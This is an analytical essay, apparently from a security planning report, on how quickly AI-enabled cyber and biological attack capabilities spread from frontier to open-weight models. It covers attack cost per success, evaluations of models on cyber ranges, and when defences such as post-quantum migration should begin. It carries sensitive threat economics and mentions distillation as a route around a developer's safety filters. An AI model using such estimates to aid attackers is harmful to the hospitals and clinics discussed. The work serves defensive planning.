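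A stolen copy of a model loses its advantage as open models catch up. If they take four to seven months, then for those months the thief has a capability that other attackers lack.

A rival can also train its own model on a closed model's answers, which is called distillation. US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of doing this with Anthropic's Fable to improve its Kimi K3, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If he is right, distillation may help explain why open models lag further on cyber tasks than overall, because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests and there would be few answers to them to copy.

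### Price per token and price per success

The price of a given level of AI has fallen very fast. Stanford's *AI Index 2025* found that a model as good as GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024. But an attacker pays for failed attempts too:

Cost per success = price per token × tokens per attempt / success rate

In UK AISI's tests, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, a 71-fold difference. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost $0.28, a 45-fold difference. The gap was smaller because DeepSeek evidently needed about 60% more tokens for the same work. Failed attempts on harder tasks would further reduce its cost advantage.

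The comparison can reverse for frontier models. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security, or about $2.30 per million tokens. That is nearly three times what Opus 4.5's tokens cost in the other test. GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy every time, so lower token prices would not have produced a success. A single release can therefore take a new capability from unavailable at any price to a few hundred dollars per success.

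Open models aren't always cheaper per success. The security firm A Security had models look for flaws planted in web applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* gives the cost per confirmed flaw as $10.49 for the open-weight GLM-5.3, $9.54 for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and $0.81 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. These figures leave out several costs of a full scan.

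As attacks get cheaper, criminals can profit from attacking poorer victims. Suppose an attack on a small clinic has a 2% chance of bringing in $5,000, or $100 on average. A criminal would lose money if each attempt cost $168 but would profit if it cost $46. A clinic that was too small to be worth attacking last year may therefore need to be in this year's plan.

### What access does not supply

The largest open models don't fit on a home computer. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 500 gigabytes of memory even at four bits per parameter, while a good consumer graphics card has about 32. A criminal can rent a server, but that costs money and leaves records. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year, so an attacker who runs everything at home may have to wait up to a year for a frontier capability.

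Skill is harder for a hostile actor to obtain. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models beat its baseline of PhD-level experts by up to 60% on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology. But a laboratory trial suggests that in 2025 there was a large gap between answering questions and getting an experiment to work.

The research organisation Active Site ran a trial from June to August 2025 and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). It randomly assigned 153 novices to use either language models or the internet alone for a series of laboratory tasks modelled on work with viruses. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core series, compared with about five in the internet-only group (6.6%).

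With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. A rough 95% interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates runs from 0.2 to 2.8, so AI could have cut the novices' chance of success by four-fifths or nearly tripled it. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69% of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the group without AI, though that difference could also have been due to chance.

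The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. It doesn't show whether late-2026 models would, since they are better at following long procedures and diagnosing problems from photographs. It also provides little evidence of how much AI helps trained biologists, who already have the skills the novices lacked. Planners need the trial repeated with current models and some experienced participants.

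### The case that knowledge is seldom the limit

Sceptics argue that few people want to commit mass murder, and that most of those who do choose a knife, a gun or a vehicle because these are easy to get and reliable. Those who try something more complicated usually fail for practical reasons. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and its own laboratories in the early 1990s, yet its biological attacks failed. Its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than the sect had hoped.

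I find this history persuasive as an argument against expecting

 a wave of complex attacks as soon as a model can explain how to carry one out. It doesn't show that better knowledge makes no difference. Suppose 1,000 people seriously want to carry out a certain attack. One in ten knows how, one in twenty could get the materials, and one in ten could organise it without being caught. If these are independent, the expected number of capable attackers is 0.5. If AI gives all 1,000 the knowledge, it rises to 5. Materials are still the tightest limit, but the threat has grown tenfold.

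The independence assumption probably exaggerates that rise, because most people who learn the chemistry from a chatbot don't have access to a laboratory, while people who already know it often do. Controls on materials would therefore stop many of the new attackers, whichever model they used.

The sceptics' case is much weaker for cyberattacks. A hacker needs no physical materials, can practise in private and can attack from a country that won't extradite him. Many criminals also want money, which gives them a motive to attack.

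### A lone offender, a gang and a state

For cyberattacks, reasonable planning assumptions might look like this:

| Actor | Likely route | Access lag | Main obstacle afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone offender | Hosted account or ready-made tool | None for what the filters miss, otherwise 4 to 7 months or more | Skill, and recognising a wrong answer |
| Criminal gang | Open-weight model on rented servers | 4 to 7 months | Turning access into money |
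| Leading state | Its own models or stolen weights | None to a few months | Political cost and fear of retaliation |

With a ready-made tool such as ARTEX, a lone offender can skip much of the preparation, but for a physical attack he still has to find the materials and do the work himself.

A gang already has people who can test a tool and put it to use. Papadatos, a critic of open release, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that a ransomware crew, unlike a hospital, can change tactics in a week. Defenders can download the same models, though, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents.

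A state may have the capability well before using it. If its own companies train the leading open-weight models, its agencies could get those models before the public does, so planners will learn more from watching the state's intentions than from the release date of the next open model.

### The April 2026 cyber result, with the lag added

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step cyber range, in 3 of 10 runs. If open-weight models trail by four to seven months, one would reach that level between August and November 2026. That period has passed, so the estimate can now be checked.

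Kimi K3 came close before the window opened. Moonshot AI released it on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder reports that it finished the range in 1 of 10 runs and averaged 17 steps. A model as good as Mythos Preview would finish no more than 1 of 10 runs about 15% of the time, so the low completion rate could be bad luck. But Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and on a separate test Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks, while the leading American models did so in 20.

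The autumn results are closer but use other tests:

- In October, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed GLM-5.3 where the closed frontier had been six to seven months earlier. Counting back from publication gives March or April, and counting from the model's release gives a somewhat earlier date.
- The same month, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model.
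- In November, the testing company Vals found that an open DeepSeek model met 73% of the objectives in two simulated networks, against 81% for a restricted OpenAI model. In the harder network it met 21 of 31, against 27, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*.

None of these shows an open model finishing The Last Ones as often as Mythos Preview did in April, so the forecast has not been confirmed at that success rate. UK AISI had cautioned that its lag estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

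A defender should still plan as if hostile actors already have the capability. If each Kimi K3 run independently has a 10% chance of success, an attacker has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten runs and a 90% chance in 22. Those 22 runs would cost about $1,000 at the $46 per run that UK AISI estimated for GLM-5.2. Open models can also already attack real software. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.

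Adding the same four to seven months to GPT-6 Astra's September release gives the next window, January to April 2027, for an open model that can solve Zero Energy. AISI calls its result for the Astra models "a floor, not a ceiling" and sees no evidence that progress in cyber capabilities will slow, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

### Predictions that events can prove wrong

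In a pre-mortem, analysts assume that a disaster has happened and work out what led to it. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026), a paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, applies this method to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. It examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute, and ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may happen.

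Asking how an attack would happen is useful because the route determines which defences would work. Banning accounts, for instance, does not stop an attacker who is running a downloaded model.

A planner can write similar predictions for a single organisation. A hospital might predict a 70% chance that its first AI-assisted intrusion will use an open-weight model, and a 60% chance that it will begin with a stolen password. The hospital should decide in advance what counts as AI-assisted and who will judge, since investigators often can't tell which model an intruder used. If the first three intrusions all come through unpatched software instead, the hospital has a reason to move money from password security to patching.

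## Deciding when a defence must begin

A defence comes too late if it starts working after the attacker can do harm. A planner can find the latest safe starting date by subtracting the defence's lead time from the expected date of the threat. Defences for secrets must start earliest, because an attacker can copy encrypted data today and decrypt it years later.

### Mosca's inequality

Most encryption on the internet still depends partly on RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which are based on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in any useful time. Quantum computers use quantum physics to do certain calculations much faster, and a large enough one could solve these problems. Nobody has built one that large yet, but cryptographers have designed replacements, called post-quantum cryptography, that they expect to resist it.

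A spy who can't read a message today can store it until he can. The Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the resulting deadline as an inequality:

X + Y > Z

X is the time the secret must stay safe, Y is the time needed to replace its protection, and Z is the time until somebody can break the old protection. If X + Y > Z, the replacement is already starting late.

Suppose a clinic's records must stay secret for 10 years, new encryption takes 5 years to install, and spies will be able to break the old encryption in 12 years. The clinic needs 15 years in total, so it should have started three years ago. If it starts today, records sent in the first two years will stop being sensitive before anyone can read them. Records sent under the old encryption between years 2 and 5 will still be sensitive in year 12, when a spy who stored them can read them, so the clinic should move its most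 sensitive data first.

Britain's NCSC reasoned the same way in 2023. It called a future quantum computer "a relevant threat now" for organisations with very valuable, long-lived data, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Agency Publishes Post-Quantum Guidance For Firms*.

### Defences that guard no stored secret

If there is no secret to steal in advance, X is zero and the start is late only when Y exceeds Z. This is true of most digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or made a program. Cloudflare's *NIST’s pleasant post-quantum surprise* (2022) explains that most signatures on the internet are short-lived, so it is enough to replace them before anyone can forge them. With the clinic's numbers, setting X to zero leaves seven years to spare.

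Large organisations can still be late. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that the agency has said new cryptography can take 20 years or more to reach all national security systems. If a threat will arrive in 12 years, a replacement that starts now and takes 20 years will finish eight years late, even if the systems protect no secrets. Some equipment also has a signature check built into its hardware. If a factory buys a controller with a built-in check in year 4 and keeps it for 15 years, the factory will depend on the old signatures until year 19.

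The threat to networks may be only months away. An open-weight model could solve a simulated network as hard as Zero Energy between January and April 2027. A hospital that needs a year to separate its networks, and starts in December 2026, would finish eight to eleven months after such a model arrived. It can disconnect its most exposed machines this week and hire someone to watch the network at night until the work is done.

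### When the date is uncertain

Nobody knows Z exactly, so the planner needs a rule that uses probabilities. Start now if:

p × L > C

Here p is the chance that the threat arrives in the period lost by waiting, L is the loss the defence would prevent, and C is the extra cost of starting early.

Suppose the hospital could start separating its networks now and finish in December 2027, or wait a year and finish in December 2028. Its planner estimates a 20% chance that the threat will arrive between those dates, and expects it to cause $4 million of damage if it does. Waiting therefore adds $800,000 in expected damage. Starting now costs $300,000 more than starting next year, because of interest and the risk that better products will soon replace the equipment. This is less than the expected damage from waiting, so the hospital should start now.

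Dividing C by L gives the break-even probability, here 7.5%. This is often more useful than the full calculation, because colleagues who disagree about whether the chance is 15% or 40% can still agree that it is above 7.5%. The $300,000 covers only the cost of acting sooner, assuming the hospital will eventually need the work. If the hospital may never need the work, C should also include some of the purchase price. The rule also omits a benefit of starting early. If the threat arrives before December 2027, the hospital will be late either way, but an early start will end its exposure a year sooner.

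For stored secrets, the relevant period is much longer. If the clinic waits a year, the records it sends between years 5 and 6 lose their protection, and they stay sensitive until years 15 to 16. A 3% chance of the threat arriving in any one year becomes a 37% chance over 15 years.

In *Digital security*, Gongora describes how organisations responded when his university colleagues showed them new encryption. They accepted that they had to act, but asked whether they could wait a few more years. That is a reasonable question, but organisations can answer it only by using p, L and C.

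### What Anthropic published about lattices

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four theoretical papers with results that unreleased Claude models had found about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Some lattice problems seem hard even for quantum computers, and two post-quantum standards from the US standards institute NIST rely on that difficulty. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a key, and ML-DSA produces signatures. Both use structured lattices, whose extra regularity makes the standards efficient.

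One paper describes a quantum algorithm that solves some structured-lattice problems faster than earlier methods once the keys are large enough. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* gives the algorithm's running time as quasi-polynomial under certain scaling, so the work grows much more slowly with key size than cryptographers had assumed. At the key sizes people use, the algorithm is far slower than existing attacks. Anthropic called the result "a limited signal" that weaknesses could turn up later, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), but the other three papers raised the company's confidence in unstructured lattices.

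### What independent cryptographers replied

A new panel of 21 researchers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, agreed that the standards are safe for now. According to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, panel member Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM said that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall well short of breaking the weakest versions. A machine doing a billion billion operations a second since the Big Bang would have done only about 2¹¹⁸.

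The panel is not fully independent. Anthropic had shown several members the findings beforehand (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption*, 2026), and IBM developed the algorithms behind both standards. But Anthropic published the papers and a computer-checkable version of the main claims, so other cryptographers don't have to rely on the panel.

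The panel expects somebody to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether improvements could ever threaten real keys. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* sets out its advice, which is to keep migrating, choose the highest security level each application can support, and use hybrids that combine schemes based on different mathematics. An attacker has to break both schemes in a hybrid, so if each had an independent 10% chance of failing, the hybrid would have a 1% chance. Stopping the migration would be worse, because it would leave organisations on RSA, which a much smaller quantum computer could break.

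An earlier result is more worrying for anyone who trusts an algorithm because it has survived years of review. HAWK, a candidate for a new signature standard, had passed two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* says that Claude Mythos Preview improved the best known attack on HAWK in 60 hours of work, effectively halving the algorithm's key strength. Nobody depended on HAWK yet, but planners should now assume that they may have to replace an algorithm at short notice. Cryptographers call the ability to do so crypto-agility.

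### What the US agencies said, and what they withheld

On 2 December the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", wording that still allows for a threat that is immediate but narrow, or widespread but not immediate.

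The NSA separately told operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle then backed the government's advice in a joint statement.

The agencies did not say which companies made the discoveries, which systems they affect, or whether an attack would need a quantum computer. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said he had been briefed on the discoveries and called them "a big deal", according to TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* (2026). He advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. IBTimes UK's *'Yes, It's a Big Deal'* adds that he called Anthropic's lattice papers a completely separate matter. The NSA's guidance is consistent with this, since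 it leaves the lattice standards unchanged.

The same guidance suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that can't yet move. That would be odd advice if the NSA expected RSA to be broken soon, though an agency keeping a secret might word its advice to hide it. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption*, in The Free Press Journal, repeats an unconfirmed report from The Information that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told staff to stop putting cryptography problems to the company's models because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". The report suggests that he thought a break was possible, but not that anyone had found one.

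A planner can act without knowing the secret. If moving a migration forward by a year costs a bank $300,000, and a break of RSA in that year would cost it $20 million, the move is worth the money when the chance of a break that year is above 1.5%. Given the briefings and the NSA's advice, that threshold seems easy to meet.

### The deadlines of June and the advice of December

President Trump's Executive Order 14412 of June 2026 set the main American deadlines. For the most important systems, Matishak and Martin give 2030 for key exchange and 2031 for signatures. They give 2035 for everything else. The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* instead says the order moved the whole federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, which may be a confusion with the key-exchange deadline. The table shows how long the old encryption would have to hold if an organisation used it until the deadline and, on the last day,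 sent a secret that had to be kept for ten years.

| Migration | Deadline | Old encryption must hold until |
|---|---|---|
| US, key exchange on the most important systems | 2030 | 2040 |
| US, everything | 2035 | 2045 |
| UK, highest-priority systems | 2031 | 2041 |
| UK, everything | 2035 | 2045 |
| Cloudflare, its own systems | 2027, previously 2029 | 2037 |

The American deadline for signatures is less demanding than it looks beside these, because most signatures only have to resist forgery until 2031.

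The December advice added urgency but set hardly any dates. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) found no timelines or technical requirements in the joint statement. The next fixed date is 1 January 2027, when an existing rule starts to require quantum-resistant algorithms in new purchases for national security systems. NSA's *News & Highlights* (2026) lists measures the agency announced on 1 October under the June order, so the new advice speeds up work already under way.

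The NCSC kept its own dates after reading the lattice papers. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, later said that the American warning strengthened the case for organisations with sensitive data to move faster. These positions are compatible because the undisclosed discoveries may include something new about RSA, which the lattice papers do not.

Cloudflare's new deadline is the best public evidence that someone who was briefed took the matter seriously, because the company has to do extra work to meet it. But Cloudflare sells security services and had a long head start. Its *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) reports that more than half of human traffic on its network already used post-quantum encryption. A hospital that has no list of the encryption it uses can't adopt the 2027 date.

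It can start with the quick steps. iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* reports that the NSA recommends making that list first and upgrading web servers to TLS 1.3, the current protocol for secure connections, and that the upgrade often needs only a change of settings. Purchases also need early attention, because some hardware has built-in protections that may be impossible to update after delivery, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*.

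### How long an official assessment lasts

In its May 2025 assessment of AI's effect on cyber threats, the NCSC judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. By December 2026, after the Zero Energy result, it thought the newest models might be able to compromise some real British companies on their own. The 2025 judgment may still prove correct, as nobody has publicly shown such an attack on a well-defended company, but it has become a poor basis for a budget.

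Nineteen months passed between the two. If hacking horizons doubled every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, they grew about 16-fold in that time.

In June 2026, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, gave a much shorter timescale. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote, as quoted in *Five Eyes alliance warns frontier AI cyber threats are ‘months’ away* (Stanciuc, 2026). They expected models capable of serious cyber harm to be publicly available within months, and they were mostly right. Criminals were using the ARTEX attack tool by August, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, though with safeguards. But "months" is too vague for a planner to schedule around or to tell when the warning has expired.

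### Review intervals and triggers

A planner can calculate how often to review an assessment by deciding how much capability growth the plan can tolerate between reviews. If the capability doubles every D months and the plan can tolerate growth by a factor of F, the interval is D × log₂ F months. For example, if the capability doubles every four months and the plan can tolerate one doubling, a review is due every four months, whereas an annual review would allow eightfold growth.

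Some changes can't wait for the next review, so the plan also needs triggers, events that start an action agreed in advance. Cloudflare gives an example of a trigger that comes too late, which is waiting to act until quantum computers beat ordinary computers at factoring large numbers, the problem that protects RSA. In October 2025 that point had not been reached, and the largest number a quantum computer had factored without cheating was 15. But even conservative estimates have quantum computers breaking RSA less than three years after they overtake ordinary ones. An organisation that needs five years to migrate would therefore start at least two years late.

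A good trigger is a capability well below the dangerous one:

Trigger level = dangerous level × 2^(−(lead time + reporting delay − access lag)/D)

Suppose the dangerous job is a 40-hour intrusion and the hospital needs 12 months to build the defence. Test results appear three months after a model's release, and attackers get the capability four months after the frontier does. The hospital therefore has to act on a model released 11 months (12 + 3 − 4) before the first one that can do the full job. With a doubling time of four months, the length of intrusion a frontier model can do grows about 6.7-fold in 11 months, so the hospital should start when tests show that a frontier model can do an intrusion of about six hours (40/6.7). If the doubling time fell to two months, that threshold would drop to 53 minutes. If the defence took only one month to build, the hospital could wait until tests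 showed that a frontier model could do the full job.

Triggers for other defences can be simpler:

| Measured event | Action to agree in advance |
|---|---|
| A frontier model reaches the calculated level on hacking tasks | Release the money for separating networks |
| An open-weight model solves a range as hard as Zero Energy | Start night monitoring and test the backups within a month |
| A published attack weakens an algorithm in use | Switch algorithms, starting with the longest-lived secrets |
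| Staff accept a fake video request in a drill | Require a second call-back for payments |

Each trigger needs a named person to check it and money set aside, or the organisation will spend months of its lead time finding a budget. A developer's own rating, such as OpenAI's "Critical", is useful only as an extra prompt to review the plan.

### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argued in a 2025 essay against relying on efforts to stop dangerous AI capabilities from spreading. The first model with a new capability is usually expensive and under its developer's control. Costs then fall and other developers catch up. Toner calls the time before the capability spreads an "adaptation buffer" and wants governments to use it to prepare society.

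The access lag is the defender's buffer. For cyberattacks it is currently about four to seven months, which is long enough to install software fixes and retrain staff but too short to replace a hospital's scanners. Any defence that takes longer than the buffer has to start before frontier models reach the capability, which is why the calculated trigger was only six hours.

Secrecy can lengthen a buffer, as it may be doing for the undisclosed encryption discoveries. Prince said that researchers had given the industry time to act before publication. Nobody knows how much time the industry has, because another group with a similar model could make the same discoveries and publish them at any moment.

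### When research overtakes procurement

Military equipment has some of the longest lead times. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. The ten years to 2040 would then bring as much progress as a century at today's pace. The US Navy plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines, which carry nuclear missiles and depend on staying hidden. Before the last one was first deployed, sensing would be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of that submarine's planned life.

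The tenfold figure is an assumption, and current evidence doesn't support it. METR estimates a doubling of the pace for Anthropic's own AI research, where a computer can check many results. Work on undersea sensors needs sea trials, which faster computers can't speed up much. If the pace doubled, the same decade would bring twenty years of progress, which is still a problem for a ship that serves for about forty years. A navy can order ships in smaller batches, leave space and power for new equipment, and keep other ways to deter an attack in case submarines become easier to find.

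### The case against planning for the fastest trend

Planning for the earliest plausible date costs money that could go to more certain needs. It can also lead an organisation to adopt a defence that later fails. In 2022 two researchers broke SIKE, a candidate for post-quantum encryption, in about an hour on one ordinary computer. An organisation that had rushed to rely on SIKE alone would have replaced working encryption with a broken scheme. Google and Cloudflare had tested SIKE in 2019 only in combination with conventional encryption, which still protected the traffic.

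False alarms also do harm. In the days before Anthropic's papers appeared, rumours spread that AI had broken the encryption protecting banks, and Elon Musk repeated them, according to Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?*. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had seen a draft, asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle". If responding to an alarm costs a company $100,000 and prevents $1 million in losses when the alarm is real, responding pays if at least one alarm in ten is real. If staff grow so tired of alarms that their response prevents only half the losses, at least one in five must be real.

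The people who raise alarms may benefit from them. Security agencies compete for budgets, and several of the eight companies that signed the December statement sell the products customers would upgrade to. In the late 1950s American officials and politicians warned of a "missile gap", predicting that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. By September 1961 American intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers.

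In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's effects to spread over decades, because organisations change slowly even when the technology doesn't. They prefer resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover, to drastic measures that make sense only if a particular forecast is right. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, similarly told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on armed forces depends mainly on how well they absorb it. The argument from slow adoption is strong for states and large institutions but weaker for criminals, who adopted ARTEX within months.

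### Measures that pay off under every forecast

Building resilience and starting early often require the same measures. A tested backup helps an organisation recover from an AI-assisted attack, an ordinary attack or a fire. A list of the encryption it uses helps whichever algorithm fails first. According to ExecutiveGov, CISA and a G7 working group advise building post-quantum protection into routine equipment replacement, so an organisation can make much of its early start through purchases it would make anyway.

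A planner can compare such steps with a rushed defence, as in this invented example. An attack would do $3 million of damage to an organisation. A full defence costs $1 million if built over two years, or $2 million if rushed in nine months. Cheap steps cost $200,000, take three months and halve the damage until the full defence is ready. The table gives the total cost, including damage, if a single attack comes on the date the threat arrives.

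| Choice | Threat in 1 year | Threat in 4 years | Threat in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait three years, then build | $4.0 million | $4.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Cheap steps now, and build at the normal pace | $2.7 million | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |
| Rush | $2.0 million | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |

The middle choice is at most $700,000 worse than the best one, while waiting can be $2.8 million worse and rushing $1 million. Rushing beats the middle choice only if the threat has more than a 53% chance of arriving within the year. A company whose secrets expire in months would seldom face a chance that high for encryption. An embassy whose cables stay sensitive for thirty years might, and it should rush the systems that carry those cables and migrate the rest at the normal pace.
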